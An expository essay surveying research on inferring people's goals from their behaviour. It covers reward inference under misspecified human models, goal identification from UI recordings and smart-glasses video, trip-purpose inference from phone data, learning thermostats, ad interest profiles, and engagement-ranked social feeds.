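Several of these simulations gave the system a badly wrong model of the person. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) investigated whether a slightly wrong model would do only slight harm.

A list of numbers, θ, represents the reward. The error in the inferred reward is the squared distance between the true list, θ*, and the inferred one, θ̃. The error in the model of the person is measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, which is zero when the two agree.

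Hong and colleagues' first result is negative, and applies when people can vary their actions continuously, as with the angle of a steering wheel. For any log and any model of the person, it is possible to construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, for whom the logged actions are the likeliest ones, and whose reward the system still gets wrong by more than half the largest possible squared error. The construction changes the person's behavior only at the exact actions in the log. In one example, if she has one particular kind of goal, she is a billion times more drawn to a tiny range around the logged action. Otherwise she behaves as the model predicts. The system's model leaves out this tendency, so the system misses what the action reveals about her goal. Hong and colleagues call such a person adversarial and unlikely in practice, which seems right.

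The good news is a bound on the average error:

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × (average KL divergence between the person and the model)

Halving the error in the model halves the bound. The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. It means, roughly, that if an action becomes less attractive to someone as her liking for a thing grows, it won't become more attractive again as that liking grows further. For example, a person who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because she comes to like chocolate even more. Most behavior probably works like this, although Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where the assumption fails.

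This result is consistent with Skalse and Abate's proof that any error in the discount factor destroys the guarantee, because Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the person's behavior best. That assumption rules out the pairs of rewards with identical behavior on which the proof depends.

The bound can also be too loose to be much use. For a wrong discount factor, Hong and colleagues show that the KL divergence is at most

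2|A|R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest possible reward, and γ̃ and γ* are the assumed and true discount factors. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.94, this comes to about 27. Two people could behave completely differently and still have a KL divergence below 27.

The experiments are more reassuring than the formula. In grid worlds, Hong and colleagues made a simulated person shortsighted, or too confident that her moves would work as planned. In Lunar Lander, they made the simulated player misjudge the thrusters or stop practicing too early. In each case, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward.

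Hong and colleagues also collected games from ten real players, who tended to crash before moving far enough sideways. A system that assumed they were skilled pilots would presumably infer that they were aiming somewhere near the wreck. The researchers trained a program to imitate the ten players, then gave the IRL system a series of models of how people play, ranging from a near-perfect pilot to the imitation. The closer the model was to the real players, the better the system located their landing pad, with no sudden failures.

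That is probably the best evidence that improving a model of people is worthwhile. But the system had to infer only one number, the position of the pad. It was given that the players wanted to land, so it never had to distinguish failed landings from deliberate crashes.

### Goals behind a phone or web session

Recordings of real people following instructions capture quirks that a programmer might not give simulated people, and researchers already had thousands of these recordings. To train software that operates websites and phones, they had given people tasks, such as booking a particular kind of truck, and saved every screen and tap. In *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories*, Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues (2025) used these datasets in reverse, showing a model the recording and having it write down the task.

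An answer counted as a match only if completing either task would also complete the other. "Purchase a train ticket to Edinburgh" is only a partial match for "Purchase the earliest train ticket to Edinburgh", because a ticket for a later train would complete only the first task. Two people who work in language technology took the same test.

| Who described the goal | Match, web | No match, web | Match, Android | No match, Android |
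|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 7% | 76% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58% | 20% | 57% | 17% |
| GPT-4 | 44% | 14% | 59% | 22% |

The remaining answers were partial matches. Both models date from 2024, and far better ones have replaced them, so the table is a poor indication of what current systems can do. Some errors were visual, such as misreading a screen or inventing a detail, and newer models should make fewer of those.

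The human errors are more instructive because seeing the screen more clearly wouldn't prevent them. In one recording, the task was to book a truck with 12-inch wheels. Only one truck on the list had them, and it was also the cheapest. Both people wrote that the user wanted the cheapest truck. In another type of case, the task was to turn on the Wi-Fi, but it was already on, so the user just opened the settings and left. People thought the user wanted to see the settings.

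On Android, the two people's descriptions matched each other 94% of the time but matched the real task only 76% of the time. Both people filled the gaps in the evidence with the same plausible guesses. Agreement between observers is therefore weak evidence that they have identified the true goal, and a benchmark that used observers' descriptions as the correct answers would have marked many of these errors as correct.

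In a Google follow-up, *Small Models, Big Results* (2025), Cohen, Halpern and colleagues had a small model summarize each screen and a second model infer the goal from the summaries. They met the same difficulty when the first model could speculate freely about the user's reasons, because its guesses interfered with inferring the goal. So they gave it a separate field for speculation and discarded the contents. On web recordings, the small system scored 0.752 and the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.730 on an F1 measure that compares descriptions fact by fact. The gap is small, given that repeating the scoring alone changes the results by about 0.016.

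Cohen and colleagues also had experts write new descriptions for 100 of the Android recordings. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.724 against the experts' descriptions and 0.635 against the original tasks. Cohen and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the original labels, and some labels were indeed unusable. One task was to delete all emails from a sender who hadn't sent any. But the user in that recording really was trying to delete emails, so some of what is counted as noise here is a real purpose that didn't show on the screen.

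### Goals seen through smart glasses

*Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes WAGIBench, a larger test run by Meta. In it, 348 participants acted out 165 scripts while wearing recording glasses, which produced 3,477 usable recordings. One script tells the wearer to put something in a recycling bin while a different kind of item is in front of her. The correct goal is to look up whether that second item can be recycled. "Goal" here means what the wearer would want the glasses to do for her, which is narrower than her reason for tidying the kitchen.

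In the multiple-choice version, a model picks the goal from four options. When the wrong options resembled the right one, people chose correctly on 93% of a subset of clear recordings, and the best model tested alongside them did so on 84%. When the wrong options were dissimilar, the scores were 97% and 91%.

Models did far worse when they had to write the goal themselves. On the full set of recordings, GPT-4.1, the best of the models tested, scored 88% on multiple choice and 55% on written goals. The 55% is an average score, although Veerabadran and colleagues describe it as how often the model produced relevant goals. Another model judged the written goals, giving 1 for a very relevant goal, 0.5 for a borderline one and 0 for an irrelevant one, so a system that made only borderline guesses would have scored 50%.

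Multiple choice is easier partly because the right answer is one of four listed options, so a blind guess is correct a quarter of the time. The wrong options also come from other scripts, so some are easy to rule out. When the right answer is to search how to train a dog to sit, the supposedly similar alternatives are looking after a tree, finding uplifting videos such as dog videos, and memorizing information. A model that detects a dog can discard two of these without understanding anything about the wearer. To write the goal itself, the model has to come up with dog training and determine that the wearer wants a search rather than, for example, a reminder to buy treats.

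The multiple-choice and written-goal formats rank models differently. A small Qwen model scored higher than a mid-sized InternVL model on multiple choice (72% to 67%) but lower on written goals (25% to 35%). Written goals are the better guide to how such glasses would perform, because in everyday use the glasses would have to infer the wearer's goal without four candidates to choose from, one of them guaranteed correct.

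Even the 55% may overstate the models' accuracy, because the judge could award full marks to a goal that differed from the script if it suited the situation. That is sensible for a product that offers suggestions, but a goal can suit the situation without being the one the wearer had in mind. As with the phone recordings, stronger models have since appeared, so these scores describe the systems of 2025.

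### The limits of scripted goals

A scripted goal is clear from the start because someone wrote it down, but Berkovitch and colleagues acknowledge that real users switch between tasks, get interrupted, and have vague goals that change. In *GUIDE*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to capture some of this by having 54 beginners think aloud while doing open-ended work in programs such as Photoshop and Excel. Someone who keeps pressing "undo" may be confused or may be refining a design, and the narration helps to show which. Models that saw only the silent video identified the user's state, out of nine possibilities, at most 44.6% of the time, and predicted what help the user needed, if any, at most 55.0% of the time. Telling the weakest model the user's state and intention raised its score on predicting help by 50.2 percentage points.

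Most scripted recordings also contain only one task, as *FC-MIR* (2025) notes of one earlier dataset. *MemU-Bench* (2026) partly addresses this with 29 phone sessions that combine several activities, such as ordering food and then playing a game, and include accidental taps and needless app switching. One session contains 179 switches between apps. However, the people operating the phones were still following an outline of the goals they were supposed to have.

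*Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) started from real use instead. For two months, 90 people typed a short statement of their intention when their phones detected a switch between apps. Training on the resulting benchmark improved models' understanding of intentions by 32 percentage points. Some of that gain may not carry over to real users, because language models generated many of the benchmark's other intentions, and these may be easier for a model to recover. The intentions are also narrow. A typical one is to order a Starbucks latte without ice through a particular delivery app, which leaves open who the coffee was for.

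All of these tests involve mainly short-term goals. The average WAGIBench clip lasts 30 seconds, and the average web recording in Cohen and colleagues' study has about seven steps. Neither would show an aim like getting fit or Alice's nine days of putting things off.

Researchers also throw out recordings that went wrong. Berkovitch and colleagues assumed that the user succeeded, and their checks removed 17% of the Android examples and about 5% of the web ones, many because the recording didn't achieve the task. Veerabadran and colleagues kept about 80% of their recordings. Such filtering is reasonable when building a fair test, but it would exclude the man at the closed café, and it probably makes systems look more accurate than they would be on an ordinary day's log.

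A real device has one advantage over these tests, because it may have months of its owner's history to draw on. But in the WAGIBench experiments, adding past recordings or app data helped less than adding sound, apparently because most of the extra material was irrelevant.

Finally, the participants had their own purposes. Meta paid them $50 an hour, and the woman at the recycling bin may not have cared whether her second item was recyclable. A system that inferred she was there for the money would have scored zero, even if that was true.

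## Wearables, phones and home devices checked against people's own accounts

People don't follow a script in daily life, so researchers have to ask them why they did something. Their answers are less certain than a script, because people forget, simplify or don't know their own reasons. But asking can uncover purposes that an experimenter would not have thought to assign.

### Why people walk dogs

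For *I Walk My Dog Because It Makes Me Happy* (2017), Westgarth, Christley and colleagues interviewed 38 people in Britain about walking their dogs. They spent about two hours with each of 12 households and had shorter conversations with owners they met out walking or at a dog show. They went along on a typical walk when they could. Westgarth also kept a diary of her own dog walks for two years.

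Dog owners said they walked mainly because the dog needed the exercise. For themselves, they most valued feeling happier and less stressed, which depended on believing that the dog was enjoying itself. They saw their own exercise as a bonus. When asked whether exercise had been part of the reason for getting his dog, one man said it hadn't, though it was a benefit. Owners rarely walked to meet people either, and another owner resented other people's dogs for interrupting his time alone.

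A few owners, however, had got a dog to exercise more, and *Why Do People Want Dogs?*, another British study, found people who expected a dog to get them out of the house for fresh air and exercise. A tracker that inferred a fitness goal from every dog walk would therefore sometimes be right. We can't tell from the interviews how often, because Westgarth and her colleagues chose participants for variety and did not count how many gave each reason.

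Surveys support the general picture. *How might we increase physical activity through dog walking?*, a 2014 review, found that the owner's relationship with the dog, including a sense of obligation, was the most important correlate of dog walking. Knowing that the dog enjoys walks made no apparent difference after accounting for how much motivation and support owners felt the dog gave them. This fits the interviews less well, but perhaps the dog's enjoyment is part of what motivates owners.

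A single owner can also walk the same dog for different reasons on the same day. In a second paper from these interviews, *Functional and recreational dog walking practices in the UK* (2020), Westgarth and her colleagues distinguished walks that owners took out of duty from walks they took partly for pleasure. One woman loved the walk after work, which cleared her head, but found the one before work another pressure. Duty walks tended to be short, close to home and fitted in before work or between rain showers. Owners took the pleasurable walks at weekends, in good weather and in greener places.

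A tracker with access to location and weather data could probably distinguish these two kinds of walk, but it could still get their purpose wrong. An hour in the woods on a Saturday looks more like a fitness walk than twenty minutes on the nearest field does, but these owners went to the woods mostly to relax.

Wrist trackers detect a walk from the rhythm of the wearer's movements, often combined with heart rate and location. Once the walk has lasted several minutes, many trackers log it as a workout, or offer to, regardless of why the wearer went out.

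The label is often fair as a description of exertion. *Dog owners are more likely to meet physical activity guidelines*, a 2019 study, includes motion-sensor readings from 28 adults in Cheshire. The median dog walker took about 2,000 more steps a day than the median person without a dog, but a difference of that size could easily be chance in such a small group. Among the 13 owners in *Dog ownership and healthy brain aging*, a 2026 pilot study, the time spent walking the dog in one week ranged from zero to 1,250 minutes.

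Researchers themselves have not agreed on how to classify dog walks. Westgarth and colleagues point out that earlier studies counted them as recreation, walking that isn't exercise, chores or transport.

### Where a phone stops, and what for

Travel researchers usually define a trip's purpose as whatever the person does at the destination, so someone who drives to a supermarket to buy food for a sick neighbor is "shopping". An activity is much easier to infer than the reason for it, so systems that misidentify activities will probably do worse at inferring reasons.

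The software first divides the day into journeys and stops. *Eight years of developing a general population smart travel survey* (Klingwort, Schouten and colleagues, 2026) describes a Statistics Netherlands app that recorded a stop whenever a phone stayed within a set distance for a set time. In a 2018 trial, researchers varied the distance from 50 to 200 meters and the time from one to five minutes.

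Home and work are relatively easy to find because people keep going back to them. *Mobility Behaviour of Immigrants in Canada* (2026) identifies home as the place where a phone is located overnight and at the start and end of the day, and work as the place where it is regularly located during the day on weekdays. It counts a short stay between two bus rides as waiting for a connection.

Other stops need more guesswork. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trip Purpose Inference from GPS Trajectories via POI Semantic Zones*, score each possible purpose roughly as follows:

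score = place × time × durationᵅ

"Place" measures how strongly the surrounding shops, offices and other sites suggest a given purpose. "Time" is how often stops for that purpose begin at that hour, and "duration" is how often they last that long. The exponent α controls how much duration counts. Duration counts less for short stops, because travel surveys tend to merge brief stops into longer ones.

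Suppose a man stops for six minutes at half past five beside a row of shops to collect his daughter from the dance school upstairs. With made-up values of 0.7, 0.08 and 0.2, and α set to 1, shopping scores 0.0112. Collecting someone, with values of 0.1, 0.12 and 0.6, scores 0.0072. If these are the only candidates, the software gives shopping a probability of 61%. The brief stay was the best clue that he wasn't shopping. Reducing α to 0.5 gives that clue less weight and raises the probability of shopping to 73%.

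Yang and colleagues applied their method to more than 81 million stops in Los Angeles. Nobody had recorded the true purpose of those stops, so they tuned the method to make its totals resemble those of a national travel survey. This reduced the mismatch in the mix of activities by 23% compared with a similar earlier method. Matching totals is useful for planning roads, but it is little evidence that individual stops are labeled correctly. If the software labels a hundred shoppers as diners and a hundred diners as shoppers, the totals are still correct, but all two hundred labels are wrong. The tuning also favored settings that gave more stops a high confidence score, although there were no individual answers to check those scores against.

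Two other studies did have individual answers. *Predicting trip purpose in a smartphone‐based travel survey* (Zahroh, Lugtig and colleagues, 2025) used the Statistics Netherlands app, in which people labeled their own stops. After cleaning, the study had 4,961 stops from 315 people and set aside about a fifth for testing. *Trip Purpose Imputation Using GPS Trajectories with Machine Learning* (Gao, Molloy and Axhausen, 2021) had almost 780,000 labeled activities from Switzerland. The table gives the share of stops that each study's model labeled correctly.

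| Purpose the person reported | Zahroh and colleagues, Netherlands | Gao and colleagues, Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Home | 95% (384 of 406) | 97% |
| Work | 80% (127 of 159) | 92% |
| Shopping | 71% (91 of 128) | 74% |
| Education | 67% (12 of 18) | 85% |
| Sport | 63% (19 of 30) | Part of leisure |
| Leisure | No such category | 85% |
| Picking up or dropping off | 54% (42 of 78) | 61% |
| Visiting someone | 52% (32 of 62) | No such category |
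| Errands | No such category | About 60% |

The Dutch model correctly inferred the purpose of 78% of all stops, but many of those were stops at home. Its accuracy falls to 67% when every purpose counts equally.

The errors mostly make sense. In the Dutch test, the model labeled 17 of the 62 visits as being at home, presumably because people tend to visit each other in houses. It labeled nine of the pick-ups and drop-offs as shopping and six as sport. Those six resemble Google's example of the parent at the golf course. In the Swiss data, about a fifth of the pick-ups and drop-offs and about a sixth of the errands were labeled "leisure". When there is little evidence about a stop, a model is right most often if it picks a common purpose, so people with less common purposes are more likely to get the wrong label.

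Zahroh and colleagues report these results mainly as balanced accuracy, which can make a rare purpose look easier to detect than it is. For visits, balanced accuracy is the average of the share of visits the model found (52%) and the share of other stops it correctly did not label as visits (97%). That average is about 75%, and a model that never guessed "visit" would still score 50%.

An app on a stranger's phone would probably do worse than the results in the table. One of the most useful inputs to the Dutch model came from the purposes people had already entered for their own stops, which a fully automatic system would not have. In Switzerland, overall accuracy fell from 85.8% to 68.0% when the model was trained only on other people's data. The Dutch model did better with a week of data than with a day, but Zahroh and colleagues still conclude that phone data cannot yet be used to predict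 trip purpose automatically, and the Dutch review of 2026 reaches the same conclusion.

### A thermostat in 2012

A phone app that mislabels a visit as being at home may do no harm if nobody acts on the label, but a learning thermostat acts on its inferences every day. The Nest, which went on sale in October 2011, was the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning. After about a week, its Auto-Schedule feature began building a heating and cooling schedule from the temperature changes people made. Auto-Away switched to an energy-saving temperature when the device had detected no movement for about two hours.

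In *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) interviewed 23 people in 19 households that had installed a Nest thermostat. Ten households also kept diaries for three weeks and sent in weekly screenshots of the schedule the Nest had made. Yang and Newman compared the diaries with the screenshots to find out why the schedules had changed.

One man was happy with his Nest thermostat in February 2012, but by August he was thinking of removing it. "We don't live by the clock," he told the interviewers. His pregnant daughter had come to stay and disliked the heat, so the family turned the temperature down for her, and the Nest treated the change as a daily preference.

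Another man spent the first week adjusting his Nest constantly "because it was fun to do". The device recorded every change correctly, but it treated his play as a wish for a different temperature every few hours and produced an erratic schedule. He erased the schedule and started again, limiting himself to three adjustments a day.

Several others worked around the problem by regularly checking the schedule and deleting settings they didn't want. A father of two switched to a manual schedule because he expected the Nest to learn from relatives who, in his view, set the temperature needlessly high or low. That would have been an error about both whose wishes the device was recording and what those wishes were.

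Auto-Away made the simpler mistake of treating an occupied house as empty. A man working in his house in Arizona noticed the room getting hot and found that the Nest had let it reach about 80°F. He turned Auto-Away off, then walked past the device once an hour for the next six hours to make sure it detected him. A week later he found that the air conditioning had run all day while he was out, but he still didn't trust the feature enough to turn it back on.

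Nine participants said the Nest thermostat remembered their settings well enough, and eight said its learning did not work well. Many of the nine kept regular hours or a constant temperature. If someone wants 70 degrees every evening, copying their past behavior gives the right result whatever their reason for it. People who kept adjusting the temperature to suit changing circumstances had more trouble.

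These numbers are not error rates. Of the 19 people mainly in charge of the thermostat, 18 were men, and most participants were affluent and keen on technology. The researchers found some participants through public posts about their Nests, which people with strong opinions are probably more likely to write.

Yang and Newman argue that more sensors would not close the gap between what a device can detect and what people intend, and they suggest letting users flag exceptions. They may be a little too pessimistic about sensors. They say a thermostat could fairly easily detect guests, and one that did might have dropped the daughter's setting when she left. It is harder to think of a sensor that would have helped with the man who was playing.

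### Suggesting a schedule

A thermostat can avoid some of these errors if occupants approve changes before it makes them. In *How Does Eco-Coaching Help to Save Energy?*, Yang, Pisharoty and colleagues (2016) studied ThermoCoach, a system that used motion sensors and Bluetooth tags to learn when a home was usually empty. It then emailed the occupants a choice of their current schedule and three alternatives, with estimated savings of 5%, 7% and 10% and a note on how much each would reduce comfort. They could activate one with a click, edit it or ignore the email.

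In the field trial, in the summer of 2014, homes with ThermoCoach saved 4.7% more energy than homes where people programmed a Nest by hand, and 12.4% more than homes where people used the Nest's automatic features. People in eight of the 13 ThermoCoach homes adopted a new schedule based on its suggestions.

ThermoCoach had no information about what temperature people liked to sleep in, or whether a dog was at home on a hot afternoon, but the occupants did and could choose or edit a schedule accordingly. That is an advantage over a device that changes the schedule by itself. We can't tell from the savings how much of the benefit came from asking people, though, because ThermoCoach also used different data, tracking when people were home while Auto-Schedule tracked their adjustments. It also proposed schedules designed to save energy, whereas the Nest often copied settings that people had chosen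 for comfort. Most of the 36 households interviewed for the study included someone with a master's degree or a doctorate, so other people might respond differently to emailed schedules.

Both thermostat studies used early Nest models, and the product line has since moved closer to ThermoCoach's approach. The cheaper Nest thermostat that Google launched in 2020 suggests small schedule changes, which the owner can accept or ignore.

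### When people's own accounts are wrong

All of these comparisons treat people's own accounts as correct, or nearly so. But after their 2022–2023 trial, the Dutch researchers decided that the transport modes and purposes people had entered were not accurate enough to train software on. Some people had left stops unlabeled, and some recordings had gaps or merged several modes of transport.

People's own accounts of the same trip can also conflict. In *Algorithms versus survey response* (Klingwort, Gootzen and colleagues, 2025), people used a travel app and filled in a web diary. The software and the diary agreed fairly well on when people were moving, but the mode of transport people gave in the diary matched the one they had entered in the app less well. They surely knew how they had travelled, so they had probably forgotten, been careless or divided the journey differently. Reports of purpose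 leave even more room for inconsistency, because the app asked for one label per stop and a single stop can serve several purposes.

Small inconsistencies in the diaries can affect measured accuracy as much as improvements in the software. According to the 2026 review by Klingwort and colleagues, minor changes to the diary labels shifted the measured accuracy of telling stops from journeys by about seven percentage points, so the three-point gap between the Dutch and Swiss results for shopping means very little.

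Interviews have a different weakness because people like to present themselves well. Ballin, Antonsson and colleagues (2021) warn in *Association of dog ownership with accelerometer-measured physical activity and daily steps* that this tendency and poor memory can both distort self-reports of exercise. Dog owners could make a good impression with either "I do it for the dog" or "I do it to keep fit." Westgarth's participants mostly did not give fitness as their reason, which makes their answers somewhat more believable.

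In her own diary, Westgarth describes starting to form a false account of her behavior. One busy day, while working from home, she played fetch in the garden with one dog and let the other sleep, telling herself that the sleeping dog was getting old and could do without a walk. Then she realized she was inventing a reason to keep working, and took them both round the block. If an interviewer had called a few minutes earlier, she might have sincerely explained that the old dog needed a rest. A log of her hours at the desk would have been better evidence of why she hadn't walked the dogs.

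## Recommendations and ad profiles checked against what users say they want

Feeds, shops and advertising networks record a great deal of user behavior but seldom ask users to explain it. Their recommenders, the software that chooses what a user sees next, work mainly from implicit feedback. Researchers have tested how well this works by showing people the results and asking whether they want them.

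### From a click to a score

A social media recommender usually starts by predicting behavior. Engineers train it on posts that users saw in the past, each with a record of what the user did next. For a new post, it estimates how likely the user is to like it, reply to it and so on. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w_like × P(like) + w_reply × P(reply) + …

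*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a predicted reply could add up to 27 times as much to a post's score as a predicted like. The posts with the highest scores go to the top of the feed.

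Suppose a like has a weight of 1, a reply has a weight of 27, and nothing else counts. A user has a 20% chance of liking a photo of a friend's baby and a 0.2% chance of replying to it, so the photo scores 0.20 + 0.054, or about 0.25. The same user has a 1% chance of liking an insulting political post and a 2% chance of replying to say it is stupid. That post scores 0.01 + 0.54 = 0.55, so it appears above the photo.

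The calculation doesn't include the user's reason for replying. Systems miss other purposes in the same way. A man buys knitting needles for his sister's birthday, and the shop suggests wool to him. When a family shares one account, the children's cartoons become part of the parents' viewing history. A woman plays recordings of rain to help her sleep, and ranking by hours played puts them far ahead of any artist she listens to.

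If a listener regularly plays rain sounds at bedtime, a music service that predicts she will play them again tonight will be right. Offering them at bedtime would be helpful, but adding them to the playlist for her morning run would not.

### The interests on Facebook's list

Advertising networks store many of their inferences as a list of interests for each user, and advertisers use these lists to choose an audience. Some networks let users see their own lists, so researchers can examine part of the user model directly and ask the user whether it is accurate.

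The NC State news release *New Study Reveals Why Facebook Ads Can Miss Target* describes two experiments by Sabir, Lafontaine and Das (2022). In the first, they created 14 new Facebook accounts, controlled each account's demographic details and activity, and tracked which interests Facebook inferred. They found that just scrolling through a page could cause Facebook to infer an interest. They judged 33.22% of the inferred interests inaccurate or irrelevant.

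For the second experiment, Sabir and colleagues recruited 146 people from different parts of the world through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. A browser extension collected each person's list of interests from Facebook, and the researchers asked participants how accurate it was. Participants had no interest in 29.3% of the topics listed, and most hadn't known the list existed. Facebook also gave a reason for each interest, but the researchers found these explanations too general and sometimes misleading.

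The two percentages are close, but the second better indicates how accurate real profiles are, because a test account has no wishes of its own and its error rate depends on which activities the researchers scripted.

Sabir blames many of the errors on missing context. He explains that if someone posts about how much they dislike green cheese, Facebook's software would probably register the topic but not the dislike, and the person might start seeing ads for green cheese. This is a milder failure than missing a purpose, because the dislike is in the text and software that understood the post would avoid the error. If someone scrolled through a page about cheese to settle an argument, understanding the text better would not reveal that purpose.

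### How much of a profile is wrong

Other audits seem to give much worse results. For *Quantity vs. Quality* (2019), Bashir, Farooq and colleagues recruited 220 people in the United States and Pakistan and showed each person 20 interests drawn at random from their profiles at Google, Facebook and eXelate, a data broker. Participants were strongly interested in only 27% of these interests.

Caravaca, González-Cabañas and colleagues (2024), in *Overprofiling Analysis on Major Internet Players*, had 154 people rate 45,310 interests from one star (irrelevant) to five (very relevant), without telling them which platform each interest came from. For comparison, the researchers built a simple profile of each person from the 25 most common topics of the websites they had visited in the previous two months.

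| Source of the interests | Typical number per person | Rated 1 star | Rated 4 or 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 317 | 29.5% | 38.6% |
| Twitter | 230 | 36.1% | 36.7% |
| LinkedIn | 67 | 21.1% | 42.0% |
| Google | 43 | 23.6% | 40.1% |
| Websites visited | 25 | 19.4% | 46.7% |

Facebook's share of one-star ratings is almost the same as the 29.3% that Sabir and his colleagues found, so the studies' findings differ less than their headline figures do. About 70% of the interests on Facebook's list are right if any rating above one star counts, and 39% are right if the rating must be at least four stars. Neither cut-off is obviously correct, because people are often slightly interested in things.

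Long lists make errors more likely. *How to measure musical preference on Facebook?* (2020) found that Facebook had linked 81% of the study's respondents to rock music and about a quarter to classical, the least popular genre. Facebook inferred an interest in rock, electronic music and hip-hop more often than respondents reported one.

Making the labels more general is an easy way to reduce errors. Farke, Balash and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Connecting Online Activities to Advertising Inferences Impact Privacy Perceptions?*, asked 170 people to review their own Google searches, YouTube videos and map activity, then choose the interests they thought Google had learned. Only 21% of the labels they chose were on Google's list. People tended to choose something specific, such as a particular team, where Google had "sports". Most still found Google's list at least somewhat accurate. Broad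 labels may also partly explain why the simple website profile did so well in the table. Someone who once looked up a score for a colleague might accept "sports", but the advertiser would learn very little from it.

Google is more accurate about demographics. Reitinger, Wen and colleagues (2023) found in *Analysis of Google Ads Settings Over Time* that its labels were correct for gender in 95% of cases and for age range in 89%, although it misclassified all four non-binary participants. Many people give Google these facts when they open an account, so this accuracy is weak evidence that it can infer what they want.

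It is hard to measure how much sharing an account reduces the accuracy of ad profiles, even for age and gender. In *The Accuracy of the Demographic Inferences Shown on Google's Ad Settings*, Tschantz, Egelman and colleagues (2018) used a survey from 2014, when Google showed two profiles for each user. One profile had the right gender for 54% of logged-in people who shared an account, compared with 66% of all logged-in people. That 12-point gap could be due to chance, since only 28 people shared an account, and the other profile showed no drop.

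A false interest in a profile does not always come from a misread click. Bashir and his colleagues compared the profiles with participants' browsing over the previous 100 days. In the median case, that browsing could explain less than 9% of the interests from Facebook and the data brokers eXelate and BlueKai. Browsing and searches together could explain 45% of those from Google. The rest may have come from older activity, from phones, or from data the companies bought. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) cites earlier findings that data brokers' demographic labels were less accurate than a coin flip. The audits therefore measure how often profiles are wrong for any reason, including but not limited to a system inferring the wrong purpose from recorded behavior.

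Many false interests also have no visible effect. *Large-scale analysis of user exposure to online advertising in Facebook* (Arrate, González Cabañas and colleagues, 2018) reports that at most 22.76% of the interests Facebook assigned to users were related to the ads they received. Advertisers also seem to reach the more relevant interests more often. Bashir and colleagues found that users rated 27% of their listed interests highly, while 49% of the ads they remembered seeing were linked to highly rated interests. People may remember relevant ads better, but Caravaca and colleagues also concluded that platforms can tell which interests are more relevant and don't share this with users or advertisers.

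### Instagram's profiles in 2026

Most of these audits describe software that companies have since changed or replaced. Newer figures are hard to get because, as Corpus and Koenecke point out, advertising platforms do not publish estimates of their data's accuracy. Researchers can still run test accounts. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) used six on TikTok, each with an assigned age group and an interest such as fitness or gaming, to measure how closely ads matched the interest. This method can detect whether a platform acts on an interest, but the accounts have no real user who could confirm that the interest is genuine.

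Instagram now shows users a plain-language list of interests, which they can edit. In *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026), Meta reported that 393 users gave 7,261 ratings of these interests and rated about 88.5% of them accurate.

This is far better than the older ad profiles, and some of the improvement is probably real. A language model proposes interests from the user's recent activity, and the system then searches the user's history for supporting events and drops interests with too few. But the comparison favors the new system because its users see only a ranked selection of their interests, whereas Bashir and his colleagues sampled interests at random from the whole list. People may also call an interest accurate without caring much about it. In a separate test of the model's interests before filtering, about 81% of the first ten matched a list that users had confirmed and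 completed themselves.

The search for supporting events catches interests that the language model has made up. It is less useful for detecting a wrong purpose, because the events did happen. If a woman spends two weeks watching videos about strollers to choose a present for her sister, the system will find plenty of support for an interest in strollers. Guo and colleagues accept that the search verifies only the behavior, so they also asked users.

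### A ranked feed against a plain one

Milli and colleagues tested what people see in a feed, rather than an interest list. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm chose for each person, while covering the page so the person couldn't read them yet. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed.

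Participants then read both sets mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. They also reported how the tweet made them feel, what emotions its author expressed, and, if it was political, whether it attacked the other side.

The table shows how much ranking changed the answers, in standard deviations. The standard deviation here measures how much the answers varied in the unranked feed.

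| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with most recent tweets |
|---|---|
| Wanted to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanted to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility toward the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |

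Twitter's own experiments had shown that ranking made people spend more time on the site. But the people in this study said they wanted the ranked tweets only very slightly more than unranked ones, and wanted the ranked political tweets less.

Engagement was therefore a poor guide to which political tweets people wanted. It was probably a somewhat better guide for other tweets, since the ranked feed did slightly better overall. The unranked feed was also a demanding comparison, because participants had chosen every account in it. Participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the results cover only one platform in one month.

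### Replying to what one dislikes

The experiment compared feeds but did not examine which kinds of engagement had misled the algorithm. Epstein and colleagues studied this question in the autumn of 2024 with 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter). They asked participants how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to detect the same values in posts. They calculated how well the two rankings agreed on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical).

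The values in posts from accounts people followed correlated moderately with their own values (0.30), but the values the algorithm promoted from among those posts correlated negatively (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive when the study was repeated.

The posts that people liked or reposted matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. The posts they replied to did not, with correlations of −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. Epstein and colleagues suggest that many replies are confrontations. When a user replies to object, the algorithm treats the reply as a sign of interest and promotes more posts of the kind the user objected to.

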